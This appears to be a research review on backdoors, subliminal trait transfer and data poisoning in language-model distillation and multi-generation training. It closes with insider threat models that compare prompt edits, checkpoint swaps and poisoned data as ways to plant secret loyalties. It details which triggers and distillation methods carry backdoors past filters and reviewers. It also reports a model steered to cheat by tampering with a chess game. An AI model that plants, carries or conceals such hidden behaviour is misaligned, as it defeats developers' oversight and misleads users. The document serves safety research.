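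Draganov and colleagues conclude that developers should also audit the trained model and examine its internal activity. Researchers disagree somewhat about how invisible the planted preferences were. According to Feng and colleagues, later investigation found that this data keeps subtle traces of the preference, which people and language models can often identify by reading it. Those traces would explain how the preference passed between unrelated models. The two findings are compatible, because a reader may notice a slant across hundreds of answers without being able to tell which to delete.

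A filter that judges examples one at a time is at a disadvantage because it can't detect small differences in frequency, which training adds up over the whole dataset. Suppose a trait makes a teacher write a certain number 1.2% of the time instead of 1%. No single example reveals this, but in 10,000 examples the expected count is 120 instead of 100, a difference of about two standard deviations, and in 100,000 it is 1,200 instead of 1,000, a difference of more than six. Tang and colleagues tested this by replacing a biased teacher's sequences with random numbers that had the same overall frequencies. This kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in their Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. A defender could add up the differences too, but only by comparing the dataset with one from an unaltered version of the teacher.

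### A laboratory that trains on its own model's answers

How much of this applies to a laboratory depends mainly on where the new model's weights come from.

If the laboratory fine-tunes its existing base model on an earlier assistant's answers, as in the arrangement Vo and colleagues describe, the teacher and student are closely related, and subliminal learning is strongest between closely related models. On-policy distillation between such models may be the most vulnerable, because the student learns from the teacher's probabilities, which filtering the text cannot remove.

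The owl experiments still don't predict the size of the effect. Their teachers had one strong preference that influenced every answer, and full fine-tuning on 25,800 examples passed on almost none of it. R1's main fine-tuning stage used about 31 times as many examples, which would favour transfer if Feng's team is right that more data increases it. But laboratories also mix answers from many sources, and in the Gemini experiments date confusion weakened as the affected teacher's share of the answers fell.

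The Gemini study is the best guide to what a successor with newly pretrained weights could inherit, because its teacher and student came from one company but had different starting weights. Retiring an altered model's weights would not be enough if its answers remained in the fine-tuning set. A covert disposition that affected the old model's ordinary answers could pass to the new model as date confusion did, and deleting the worst examples might not prevent it.

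Replacing the answers worked best, but this remedy is harder to apply when the trait is unknown. The laboratory could not identify the 5% of prompts that matter, so it would have to regenerate all of the suspect model's answers. It would also need a teacher it trusts, such as a checkpoint from before the alteration. Another developer's model could serve as the teacher, but its own traits might pass to the new model.

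## Experiments on new models: do hidden triggers pass from teacher to student?

The traits in those experiments left at least faint traces in the teacher's everyday answers. A backdoor should leave almost none, so a student could train on a hundred thousand of the teacher's answers that include no example of the hidden behaviour. Whether the student still picks it up depends on the prompts the developer uses and how much of the teacher's output the student learns from.

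### Three ways to learn from a teacher

The simplest method uses sampled text. The teacher answers a set of prompts, and the student trains on the finished answers as if people had written them. If Q(rᵢ) is the probability that the student gives to the i-th token of the teacher's answer, training lowers

L_text = −Σᵢ log Q(rᵢ)

The student learns which token the teacher chose at each point, but not how close the teacher came to choosing another.

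Distillation from full probabilities keeps that information. At each position the student tries to match the probability P(v) that the teacher gives to every token v that could come next:

L_full = Σᵢ Σᵥ P(v) log [P(v) / Q(v)]

The sum is zero only when the two models agree everywhere. Researchers often keep just the likeliest tokens to save memory.

Suppose a backdoor has slightly disturbed the teacher, so that even without the trigger it begins a refusal 1% of the time on some harmless question, compared with 0.1% for a clean model. A single sampled answer probably won't reveal the difference, but a student trained on the teacher's probabilities gets the 1% figure every time the question comes up.

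On-policy distillation, which DeepSeek used to build V4, works on text that the student writes and lowers the same kind of sum with the two models' roles exchanged:

L_on = Σᵢ Σᵥ Q(v) log [Q(v) / P(v)]

This exposes how the teacher would continue text that it would never have written itself, including the student's mistakes.

With all three methods, if no prompt contains the trigger, the teacher never produces its triggered behaviour during training, so only side effects of the backdoor can reach the student.

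### Ordinary backdoors mostly stay behind

*Pay Attention to the Triggers* (De Muri, Vero and colleagues, 2025) tested six backdoors from earlier research, each of which made a Llama 2 model help with harmful requests when its trigger was present. The team distilled each backdoored model into a clean Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion weights, using the teacher's full output probabilities on Alpaca, a popular public set of instructions. It then gave teachers and students 300 harmful requests, with and without the trigger.

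With the trigger present, the teachers gave harmful answers to between 10.3% and 93.3% of requests, and the students did so for between 0.7% and 5.7%. The students also gave a few harmful answers without the trigger. Adding it raised a student's rate by at most three percentage points, and for three of the six students it made no difference or lowered the rate.

One of the six used a trigger from *Sleeper Agents*, whose backdoors often survived when the same model went through safety training. Here the trigger worked 21.0% of the time in the teacher and 5.7% in the student, so a backdoor that survives safety training doesn't necessarily pass to a new model.

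Five of the six teachers obeyed their triggers less than 40% of the time, so their students had little trigger behavior to inherit. The sixth case is more convincing evidence that triggers mostly don't pass to students, because the rate fell from 93.3% in the teacher to 2.0% in the student.

De Muri and colleagues attribute the failure to the transfer data (the prompts and answers used for distillation). The trigger words appeared in about 1% of Alpaca's instructions or in none. Choosing rare words as triggers hides them from users, but it also means the student sees few or no examples of them in training.

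### When the trigger is common in the transfer data

The team then built backdoors whose triggers used ordinary words that occur often in the transfer data. A Llama 3 student with 3 billion weights now answered in French, the planted behaviour, on 62.8% of triggered prompts and 1.9% of others. A backdoor that unlocked harmful answers worked 23.9% of the time.

To check that the common words were responsible, the researchers removed every example containing any of them, then restored the examples in stages. The more examples they restored, the more strongly the backdoor passed to the student.

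An attacker therefore has to know something about the data that the developer will use, though a rough guess may be enough. When the team chose the trigger for Alpaca but distilled on other data, the student still answered in French on 50.2% of triggered prompts after training on programming tasks, 13.4% after real chat logs and 10.6% after mathematics, while students of a clean teacher never did.

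The harmful-answer backdoor gives weaker evidence on this point. It worked 7.8% of the time after training on chat logs and 8.9% after training on programming tasks. De Muri and colleagues count this as transfer because the rates without the trigger were only about 2%. But students of a clean teacher gave harmful answers about 9% of the time, so on those datasets the trigger only raised the rate to roughly that of a student with a clean teacher.

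An outsider has to guess the transfer data from what is popular, while an insider could look it up.

Some students often gave harmful answers even without the trigger, so the behavior was no longer hidden. A Qwen teacher gave harmful answers to 4.3% of requests without the trigger, while its student did so for 45.3%. In another pair, whose teacher and student came from different developers, the student was about equally harmful with and without the trigger. A standard safety test would have flagged both students as harmful, but it wouldn't have shown that a backdoor was the cause.

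### Sampled text against full probabilities

Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, compared two of the methods directly. They trained Qwen and Gemma teachers to refuse every request that contained a trigger, then distilled each teacher into two students, one the same size and one smaller. The transfer data was either 3,000 everyday questions or 3,000 number sequences. Three of the four triggers were rare strings, and the fourth was made of common words.

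The teachers refused 98.5% to 100% of triggered requests. Students that learned from sampled text refused 1.72% on average, slightly less than models that had never been distilled (2.19%). Students that learned from full probabilities refused 20.47%.

The highest rate was 85.5%, in a Gemma student that learned from full probabilities on everyday questions, with the common-word trigger. Across all four students in that setting, the common-word trigger averaged 57.5% and the rare ones about 22%, which supports De Muri and colleagues' explanation.

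Still, 22% is far above what their six rare-trigger backdoors achieved with the same method. This may be because assistants can already refuse requests, so the student only had to learn when to refuse. A student taught to give harmful answers has to overcome its safety training. Zhang and colleagues saw something similar in poisoned pretraining, where only the backdoor for harmful requests failed.

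Mansurov and colleagues at first found no transfer, because they counted a success only when the student repeated the planted refusal sentence word for word. Every student scored zero. The students had learned to refuse in their own words, which a language model acting as judge detected. The judge agreed with human labels on 98% of 50 sampled answers. Most of the experiments ran only once, so individual percentages could change if they were repeated.

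The same team also tested a broader change by training teachers on the questions or practice material of two science benchmarks. On average, this improvement passed to students more easily than the backdoor did, even through sampled number sequences, but the results varied by model and benchmark. The smallest Qwen student rose from 50.00% to 56.31% on one benchmark, while the control, a student whose teacher lacked this training, fell to 47.44%. On the other benchmark, the advantage over the control was only 1.52 points, or about three questions. The Gemma students gained almost nothing on the first benchmark.

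### On-policy distillation and a few triggered prompts

Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*, deliberately included the trigger in the transfer data. They used sets of about 10,000 prompts without answers. When 0.5% of the prompts (about 50) contained the trigger, the students gave harmful answers to between 31.7% and 71.7% of triggered requests, depending on the teacher-student pair. The largest pair had a teacher with 32 billion weights and a student with 8 billion.

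At 2% exposure, the team compared four methods on one pair of models:

| Method | Success with the trigger | Harmful answers without it |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy distillation | 89.2% | 15.8% |
| Sampled text | 56.7% | 6.7% |
| Full probabilities on the teacher's text | 61.7% | 8.3% |
| On-policy loss on the teacher's text | 53.3% | 16.7% |

The method in the bottom row used the same loss as on-policy distillation but did not train the student on its own writing, and it did no better than the older methods. So on-policy distillation's advantage seems to come from training the student on text it wrote itself.

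Sampled text also did far better here than in the refusal experiments. The prompts in those experiments had no planted triggers, so nothing set off the behaviour in the teacher. Here, about 200 prompts contained the trigger, and the teacher answered accordingly. Exposure to the trigger seems to matter at least as much as the method.

When the student trains on text sampled from the teacher, though, the harmful answers are in the training data, where a developer could find and delete them. Under on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers, and at first they are mostly harmless. The team removed every harmful answer the student produced and trained only on the rest, but the backdoor still passed to the student.

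The teacher's probabilities explain how. Let P_T(v) be the teacher's probability for token v when the trigger is present and P_C(v) its probability when the trigger is absent, and define

δ(v) = log [P_T(v) / P_C(v)]

Compared with a step on the clean probabilities, one training step on the triggered ones changes the student's score for v by an extra amount proportional to

Q(v) [δ(v) − δ̄]

where δ̄ is the average of δ, weighted by the student's own probabilities. Tokens that the trigger favours more than average go up, whether or not the student wrote them.

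Suppose a student refuses 90% of the time and complies 10% of the time, and the trigger raises its teacher's chance of complying from 5% to 80%. The extra push towards complying is 0.1 × (2.77 + 1.12), or about 0.39. If the student's chance of complying were 0.1% instead of 10%, the push would be about 90 times smaller. So on-policy distillation should most easily pass on behaviours that the student already has some chance of producing. The results loosely fit this prediction. Swapping a "positive" label for a "negative" one passed to the student more than 90% of the time, and talking like a pirate did so between 69% and 77% of the time.

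When Fu and colleagues averaged away the difference between the teacher's triggered and clean probabilities, the student behaved almost the same with and without the trigger. They used this result to build a defence that compares the teacher's probabilities on each prompt with those on a reworded version, and uses the reworded version's probabilities where the two differ too much. The defence cut the trigger's success rate from 89.2% to 15.0%. The rewording targets rare words, so a trigger made of common words might get through. Stricter settings also lowered the student's scores on general tests.

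This attack requires both an altered teacher and a way to put triggered prompts, which look harmless, into the transfer data.

### A backdoor carried by number sequences

Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Owls* that a backdoor can pass from teacher to student without exposing the student to the trigger. They trained a 9-billion-weight Qwen model to answer in French whenever the prompt included a female name, then had it continue number sequences. They trained fresh copies of the original model on about 90,000 of these sequences, which contained neither names nor French.

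The copies answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with a female name, compared with 95.5% for the teachers, and on none with a male name or no name. The copies also answered in French on 20.2% of prompts with female names that the teachers had never trained on, so they had learned something like the general rule.

This is subliminal learning, as with the owls, but the student acquired a condition as well as a preference. That weakens the suggestion that conditional behaviour is too complex to pass from teacher to student this way. Dubiński and colleagues say they studied backdoors partly as a stand-in for secret loyalties, which are harder to elicit and measure.

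The conditions favoured transfer. The teacher and students started from identical weights, and the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for number tokens. The team also kept only the half of the sequences that were most characteristic of the altered teacher, which no developer would do by accident. The rate ranged from 15.0% to 38.8% across the three runs. When the researchers let the fine-tuning adjust more parts of the network, the rate never rose above 1.0%.

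Sampled text also passed on the backdoor, but only with far more data. One student trained on 4.5 million sequences first answered a female name in French after about 3.4 million examples. Its rate of French answers peaked at 17.0% and fell to 8.5% by the end. Mansurov and colleagues used 3,000 sequences, so their finding that sampled text carries no backdoor may hold only for small amounts of data.

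In the same study, a general disposition passed more fully from teacher to student. The team steered a model to cheat in a chess game it could win only by tampering with the game. Students trained on that model's number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the model before training. This experiment used a different model and settings from the French experiment, so the two experiments' rates are only roughly comparable.

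### A bias that needs no rare trigger

Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, planted a behaviour that appears across a whole type of task. In their scenario, a few of the contractors who write training examples slip in some that advertise an invented company in summaries of product reviews.

The team added 25 such examples to a teacher's 10,000 fine-tuning examples, a poison rate of 0.25%. The teacher, a Gemma model with 9 billion weights, then advertised the company in 69.4% of its review summaries. A student with 2 billion weights, trained on the teacher's sampled answers, advertised it in 76.9%. Neither model advertised the company on other tasks.

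The student scored higher than its teacher in every pair of models that the team reported for this test, including pairs from different developers, although the difference in the main pair is smaller than the variation between runs. A likely reason is that poisoned examples made up a larger share of the student's training data. The student trained on 5,000 examples, 500 of which were review summaries. If the teacher advertised in 69.4% of those summaries, the student saw about 350 advertisements, or 7% of its data, compared with 0.25% for the teacher.

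When the planted examples covered many kinds of task instead of one, the bias spread further in the student. With 50 planted examples, the teacher advertised in 5.6% of answers on tasks that neither model had trained on, and the student did so in 33.4%.

Filters didn't catch the planted examples. Their wording was more predictable to a language model than that of the clean examples, and a model asked to score them for bias rated them about the same as ordinary text. In an attack on a real product, the company's name would be the obvious thing to search for, but only once someone suspected it.

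Chaudhari and colleagues found that learning from full probabilities raised the rate by up to four percentage points. The student can already learn the bias from ordinary text, so the probabilities add little. For the refusal backdoors, the same change raised the rate from almost zero to 20%.

### Is a narrow trigger harder to pass on?

The table compares the main results. The success rate for the advertisements is the share of review summaries that contained one.

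| Study | Hidden behaviour | Trigger in the transfer data | Student learned from | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Muri and colleagues | Harmful answers (six backdoors) | Rare or absent | Full probabilities | 10% to 93% | 1% to 6% |
| De Muri and colleagues | French | Common words | Full probabilities | 92.1% | 62.8% |
| Mansurov and colleagues | Refusal | Mostly rare | Sampled text | About 100% | 1.7% |
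| Mansurov and colleagues | Refusal | Mostly rare | Full probabilities | About 100% | 20.5% |
| Fu and colleagues | Harmful answers | In 2% of prompts | On-policy distillation | At least 85% | 89.2% |
| Dubiński and colleagues | French | Absent | Probabilities of number tokens | 95.5% | 23.5% |
| Chaudhari and colleagues | Advertisements | None needed; review tasks included | Sampled text | 69.4% | 76.9% |

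A narrow trigger is generally harder to notice and harder for a student to inherit than a broad disposition, because the behaviour appears less often on ordinary prompts. If it appears in a share q of the answers to those prompts, a student trained on N sampled answers gets about qN examples of it, and a reviewer who reads M of the answers at random has a 1 − (1 − q)^M chance of seeing at least one.

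Suppose a developer takes 800,000 answers from an altered teacher, as many examples as in R1's main fine-tuning stage, and a reviewer reads 300 of them:

| Share of answers showing the behaviour | Examples the student gets | Chance that the reviewer meets one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8,000 | 95% |
| 1 in 3,200 | 250 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | Less than 1 | 0.03% |

The middle row is the problem for a defender, because the student trains on the whole set while the reviewer sees only a sample. A behaviour could be common enough for the student to inherit but too rare for the reviewer to notice. In the poisoning experiments of Souly and colleagues, a few hundred examples were enough to plant a backdoor, though the number needed in distillation may differ. Reading every answer would solve this only if the reader could recognise the behaviour.

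The calculation covers only sampled text, and most of the exceptions in the table come from methods that give the student more information. Training on the teacher's full probabilities passed on some rare triggers, and training on number sequences passed on a trigger that never appeared in them. Both are real exceptions but weak ones, because most of the backdoor did not reach the student. The number-sequence result also depended on closely matched models and particular training settings.

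Exposure to the trigger during distillation is a stronger exception. On-policy distillation passed on a narrow backdoor almost completely when a small share of the prompts contained the trigger, and a backdoor triggered by common words passed on without any planted prompts. The drawbacks for the attacker are that someone has to supply the triggered prompts or predict what the data will contain, and that some of the students misbehaved without the trigger, which would draw attention to them.

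The advertisements fit the rule least well. They appeared only in review summaries, so an evaluator who never asked for one would have missed them. The student still inherited them in full, because the developer's transfer data included that task. A secret loyalty that affected only questions about one country's politics, for example, could behave the same way. It would not show up in most tests, but it would pass to any successor that learned from the old model's answers on that subject.

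## Experiments over many generations: decay, persistence and repeated exposure

Those experiments stopped after one student model. A laboratory that trains each new model on the previous one's answers repeats that training step every generation, and a trait that weakens a little each time could disappear after a few rounds or level off. A few researchers have followed planted traits through longer chains, all with models far smaller than a leading laboratory's.

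### Ten generations of owls

Vo and colleagues ran their owl experiment in three separate chains of ten generations. Each chain's teacher trained on 90 examples whose answers all named the owl, then wrote 30,000 number sequences. A fresh copy of the original model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on the sequences that passed a filter that rejected words, then wrote new sequences to train the next copy.

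Only the teachers were trained on text about owls. Every later model started from the same unmodified weights, so it could inherit the trait only through its predecessor's numbers, not by retaining it through further training or by seeing the owl text again.

The team asked each model 20 questions that required it to choose an animal, three times each, and counted the answers that mentioned an owl. A human checker reviewed 340 answers and agreed with the automatic count on all of them.

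| Chain | Teacher | Generation 1 | Generation 10 | Average share kept per generation after the first | Same, fitted to all ten generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 53.3% | 20.0% | 0.897 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 100% | 58.3% | 18.3% | 0.879 | 0.930 |
| 3 | 100% | 55.0% | 25.0% | 0.916 | 0.913 |
| Together | 100% | 55.6% | 21.1% | 0.898 | Not given |

The largest loss came at the first step, when the training material changed from sentences about owls to numbers. The nine later steps were all of one kind, so it makes sense to average over them alone:

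(0.211 / 0.556)^(1/9) ≈ 0.90

Each generation's rate was about 90% of the previous one's. At that pace, the rate halves about every 6.4 generations (ln 0.5 / ln 0.898 ≈ 6.4).

Vo and colleagues get the same average, 0.898, from the two endpoints. Their fitted values are a little higher, and the uncertainty ranges for the three chains run from 0.826 to 0.977, which would mean a half-life of anywhere from under 4 generations to about 30. A constant rate also fits the second chain badly. It predicts that 30.4% of answers would mention owls at generation ten, but only 18.3% did.

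The decay also seems to have slowed. The average share kept per generation was 0.86 between generations one and five and 0.93 between five and ten, so the half-life roughly doubled, from 4.6 generations to 9.6. The rate might therefore level off above zero. A fitted curve with a floor, estimated at 23%, matched the data slightly better than a curve that falls to zero. But the last measured rate was already a little below 23%, and the team treats the floor as a hypothesis. Ten more generations might settle the question, because the curve without a floor falls to roughly 9% by generation 20.

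A generation here is one round of training on a predecessor's output and has no fixed length. The trait would take more than six years to halve if a developer trained a new generation every year, and about one year if it did so every two months.

### A trait that one prompt hid

The models wrote their numbers, trained and took the test under Qwen's default system prompt. When Vo and colleagues left the system prompt empty, none of the 180 answers from the generation-ten models mentioned an owl. The teachers still mentioned owls in 75% to 87% of their answers with the empty prompt, so the test could still detect the preference.

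The trait was still present inside the models. The team built a probe from the shift that fine-tuning had caused in the teachers' activations, relative to the original model's, and measured how far each later model had shifted in the same direction. They scored each chain using only the other two chains' teachers, so that its own teacher could not influence the result. With the empty prompt, the generation-ten models' score was positive on all 20 questions and about 30% as large as under the default prompt.

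A more direct test took the shift that separated a generation-ten model from the original and added it to the original model's activations. The original then mentioned owls in 18.9% of its answers under the empty prompt, even though the generation-ten models mentioned none. The same procedure with a control model, whose parent had no planted preference, produced no mentions of owls.

The students most likely learned to show the preference only in the setting where they had trained, much like the student that preferred wolves in the work of Nief and colleagues. The internal measure also faded more slowly than the behaviour over ten generations. Under the default prompt, it was still 57.5% of the teachers' value when the rate of owl answers had dropped to 21.1%.

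The probe has two weaknesses as a detector. Its positive scores are not specific to owls, because a comparison direction built only from questions about dolphins also gave positive scores. Building the probe also required the altered teachers, which a developer looking for an unknown change wouldn't have. No one has tested whether a model that no longer shows the trait under any prompt would still pass it on.

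### Why real chains might decay faster

Of the three chains' teachers, the team fixed the first in advance but chose the other two because an unusually large share of their number sequences passed the filter. Eight teachers, trained identically except for random variation, all named owls every time, but the share of usable sequences ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%.

In the chain that began with the 1.5% teacher, the trait disappeared at the first step. That teacher produced only 444 usable examples, and its student mentioned owls in 2 of 60 answers, about the same rate as the untouched model on the same questions. To test whether the small amount of data was responsible, the team cut a successful teacher's output to 444 examples. Students trained on this reduced set mentioned owls in 3.9% of answers, compared with 36.7% for a student trained on the full set. A strong trait in the teacher was therefore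 not enough without a large amount of its output.

Other conditions also helped the owl preference persist. The team used low-rank training, and Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappeared under full fine-tuning. All the models shared their starting weights. Laboratories mix in text from people and other models, but the team did not. The figure of 0.90 is thus an average for three chains run under favourable conditions, and applying it to a commercial model would be risky.

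### Seven traits in ordinary text

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) let each model answer questions about everyday dilemmas, then trained a fresh copy of the starting model on the answers. (An idempotent step changes nothing more when repeated.) Unlike number sequences, these answers could show the trait openly. The researchers planted seven traits, including sycophancy, hopelessness, contempt for humanity, superstitious optimism about luck, and pessimism about the chipmaker Nvidia's shares. Another language model scored each generation's answers from 1 to 100 for how strongly they showed the trait.

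Most traits faded or held steady, and more data helped them last. With 250 or 1,000 answers per round, a mystical persona that the team called "bliss" kept a nearly constant score, and in a longer test it persisted for at least 20 rounds. It decayed more slowly than the owl trait, though the two studies measured their traits so differently that they can only be compared loosely. Readable answers probably also carry more of a trait than filtered numbers do.

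The team mainly wanted to know whether traits would grow, which it defined as a score at least 15 points above the first altered model's in the fourth round or later. When models wrote free-form documents instead of answers, this happened in 12 of 270 runs. Among models that answered questions, growth depended on tiny details. Superstitious optimism grew when the first model had trained on 24 examples, but fell almost to zero by the sixth round when it had trained on 26. When the team repeated several cases of growth with a newly trained first model, the trait grew again in only 1 of 170 attempts. Where traits grew, the writing usually deteriorated, in one case into strings of lucky emojis, which users would notice.

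Preference training was the exception. Roe and colleagues labeled the latest model's answers as better than the original model's and kept training the same weights each round. Under many settings, optimism about luck and the bliss persona grew stronger over the rounds, while the text stayed mostly coherent. This growth almost entirely disappeared when every round restarted from the original weights.

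Keeping the same weights between rounds was not enough to make the trait grow, because a document-writing model that trained continuously on its own output showed no growth. The preference training also pushed each model further from the original in the same direction. OpenAI's nerdy reward similarly pushed steadily towards goblins. An insider who altered such a reward could therefore produce a trait that strengthens with each round, at least while the developer keeps updating the same weights.

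Roe and colleagues used only 12 questions for each trait, small training sets and two families of open models, and their largest model had 70 billion weights. They describe their results as early evidence that a planted trait is unlikely to grow in later models, and they don't claim that this holds for training at leading laboratories.

### What model collapse implies for rare triggers

Earlier research on training models on their own output focused on loss of quality. The best-known result is model collapse, which Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) described in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. Successive models first lose the rare features of the original data and later much of its variety.

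The reason is sampling. If the next model trains on M samples, a feature with a probability below 1/M should appear in them less than once on average, so it may be missing entirely. Later models' output would then not bring it back. The experiments used a language model with only 125 million weights, but the sampling argument doesn't depend on the model's size.

Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, calculated how quickly this happens in a simplified setting. Each generation learns only how often each word occurs, from a sample as large as the original text. If a word appeared c times originally, the chance that the model can still produce it after k rounds is at least

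1 − e^(−c/k)

For a word that appeared 250 times, the chance is almost 100% after 10 rounds and at least 92% after 100. For a word that appeared once, the lower bound after 10 rounds is only about 10%.

A word that appears in 250 documents, the number Souly and colleagues needed to plant a backdoor, fades slowly over generations. A backdoor can disappear faster, because a student that learns from text sees the link between trigger and response only if the trigger turns up in the teacher's prompts or answers, however many examples the teacher saw. *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (2025) found that training on synthetic data strongly resisted ordinary poisoning, mainly because triggered queries were rare among the prompts that produced the data.

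Side effects can still carry a trigger. For example, the French-answering backdoor of Dubiński and colleagues kept about a quarter of its success rate in the students. If each later generation also kept a quarter of the previous one's rate, the backdoor would work less than 2% of the time by the third student in the chain. None of the chains described here carried a backdoor, so this is only a guess.

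An experiment on image generators suggests that a loose test can overstate how well a rare feature survives. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, trained each generator on a mixture of real images and its predecessor's output. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the images as bags, but the share of the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of its original level. The team had added noise between rounds, which pushed images of other things into the bag category. A loose test for a backdoor might similarly count any odd reaction to the trigger as success, even after the intended action had mostly gone.

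### When the same poisoned data comes back

In the experiments described so far, each new model trained only on the previous one's output. Researchers found early on that mixing in real data slows collapse, and *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) analyses that case separately from training on synthetic data alone. Shumailov and colleagues found only minor degradation when they put 10% of the original data back in each round. Their original data was clean, but if a developer's original data contained poison, putting it back would preserve the poison too.

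A small calculation shows how different this is from inheritance. It is an illustration, not a finding. Let p be the share of a model's answers that show the trait. Suppose the next model inherits a fraction a of that share, and the reused poisoned data adds a further amount b:

next p = a·p + b

If b is 0, the trait shrinks by the factor a each time and dies away. If b is above 0 and a is below 1, the trait settles at the level where the next p equals the current one:

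p = b / (1 − a)

With a = 0.5 and b = 0.1, that level is 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. The table starts from a model that always shows the trait.

| Generation | Inheritance only (b = 0) | Poisoned data reused every time (b = 0.1) | Poisoned data deleted after generation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 30% | 30% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 22.5% | 7.5% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 20.1% | 0.2% |

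The starting level makes no difference in the long run. If a developer discovers the trait, discards the old model and all of its answers, and pretrains a new one without removing the poisoned data, the new model starts at 10%. If each later model learns from its predecessor's answers and the same data, the next two show the trait 15% and 17.5% of the time, and the rate approaches 20% again.

A small dose also has a larger effect when inheritance is strong. With a = 0.9, close to the owls' average, b = 0.02 is enough to hold the trait at 20%.

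Zhang, Du and Luhan give an equation of the same form for how often a rare category appears in each new training set. When they add no noise, the expected share is

(1 − α)·r + α·g

Here α is the fraction of the training set that the previous model generated, r is the category's share of the real data, and g is the category's share of the previous model's output. If every model copied its training mix exactly, the category's share would settle at r. A larger α would slow this convergence but not change the final share.

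In practice, a and b would not stay fixed. In the owl experiment, a rose over ten generations, and poisoned data can add little to a trait that a model already shows in most answers. Mixing in clean answers would lower a, as it weakened date confusion in the Gemini experiments. None of the experiments in this section measured both values for one planted trait. There is better evidence that b can be above 0. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, models of several sizes acquired the backdoor after each was pretrained from scratch on poisoned data. Developers do reuse pretraining text, as DeepSeek did when it built V4's corpus from V3's.

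For a rare trigger, a is probably close to zero. Each new model would then have the backdoor about as strongly as the poisoned data can plant it, and deleting the data would almost eliminate the backdoor from the next model with new weights. A broad disposition could last much longer. If a were 0.9, the models' own answers would keep passing the trait on after the data was deleted, and it would take more than six generations to fall by half.

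## Threat models: how durability affects an insider's choice of route

An insider would not always want the change that lasts longest. Planting documents in next year's pretraining data would not help someone sway a decision next week. A prompt edit is of little use to an insider who wants years of influence, because a colleague may soon overwrite it. Anyone building a threat model has to weigh how long a change lasts against how likely it is to work, how soon it takes effect, and how much the altered model can do while the change lasts.

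### An expression for the stakes

One simple way to combine these considerations is

S = p · Σₜ sₜ · rₜ · aₜ

Here p is the chance that the change takes effect in a model that people use. For each month t, sₜ is the chance that the change is still present and unnoticed, given that it took effect. The model's reach, rₜ, is how many people or systems rely on it, and its authority, aₜ, is how much it can do without a person checking. The units of reach and authority are arbitrary, so S is useful only for comparing changes.

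Most of the evidence on durability concerns sₜ. Reach and authority can matter just as much, and they can grow without any further effort by the insider. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that the share of Anthropic's AI research and development that its model Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. If a change had stayed hidden in such a model throughout those six months, the stakes would have been far higher at the end than at the beginning.

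S describes possible influence, but an insider would also consider legal risk. Banerjee and Aarne write that an employee who is caught may face civil liability and prosecution under US espionage laws. If no foreign government is involved, prosecutors would probably rely on a computer-crime statute. Banerjee and Aarne know of no court that has tested whether that statute covers an employee who subverts a model through legitimate access.

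### A comparison of the three routes

Suppose an insider cares about the next 36 months, and reach times authority equals 1 in every month. The table lists the other assumptions. They are invented, though the 12-month limit on a swap is close to the service life of several Claude models.

| Assumption | Prompt edit | Checkpoint swap | Poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that it takes effect | 90% | 50% | 30% |
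| Delay before it reaches users | None | None | 6 months |
| Chance, each month, that it ends or somebody notices it | 50% | 5% | 3% |
| Latest possible end | Month 36 | Month 12, when the model retires | Month 36, because successors use the same data |

The prompt edit scores 0.9 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …), or about 1.8. The swap scores 0.5 × (1 − 0.95¹²) / 0.05, or about 4.6. The poisoned data is in force for at most 30 months and scores 0.3 × (1 − 0.97³⁰) / 0.03, or about 6.0, the highest of the three even though it fails 70% of the time.

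Now change one assumption, the months in which influence matters:

| When influence matters | Prompt edit | Checkpoint swap | Poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally in all 36 months | 1.8 | 4.6 | 6.0 |
| Only in the first month | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Only in the last month | Almost 0 | 0 | 0.12 |

If only the first month counts, the order reverses, and the poisoned data is useless because it has not reached any users yet. If only the last month counts, the poisoned data is the only route with a realistic chance, about one in eight.

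The ranking also depends on the other assumptions. If the poisoned data had less than about a 23% chance of taking effect, the swap would come first in the top row. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a research note by Tom Davidson, suggests that putting a secretly loyal model into production in place of the real one could be much easier than a sophisticated poisoning attack. Davidson suspects that leading companies do not reliably prevent such a swap today. But if a company verified the fingerprint of the weights at every release, and this cut the swap's chance of working to 5%, the swap would score about 0.5 and fall behind the prompt edit, which could move it from near the top of the ranking to the bottom.

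The routes can also work together, which the calculation does not account for. In one of Davidson's scenarios, a loyalty stays inactive in the weights until somebody inside the company supplies a password during deployment. A brief deployment change could then matter a great deal, because it would activate an earlier and more durable one.

### What works against a lasting change

The most obvious drawback of starting early is the delay, because a planted document has no effect until the developer trains a model on it and releases that model. In the meantime, the event the insider had in mind may pass, the developer may drop the dataset, or the insider may change jobs.

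The effect is also uncertain. Banerjee and Aarne describe outsiders' poisoning of pretraining data as a "spray and pray" operation, because the attacker cannot control whether the text passes the filters, gets selected, or influences the model as intended. They think an insider who targets post-training data is more likely to succeed, since an insider can learn how the filters work and developers probably vet this data less strictly. Even so, the insider would have to guess how the data will affect a model that does not exist yet.

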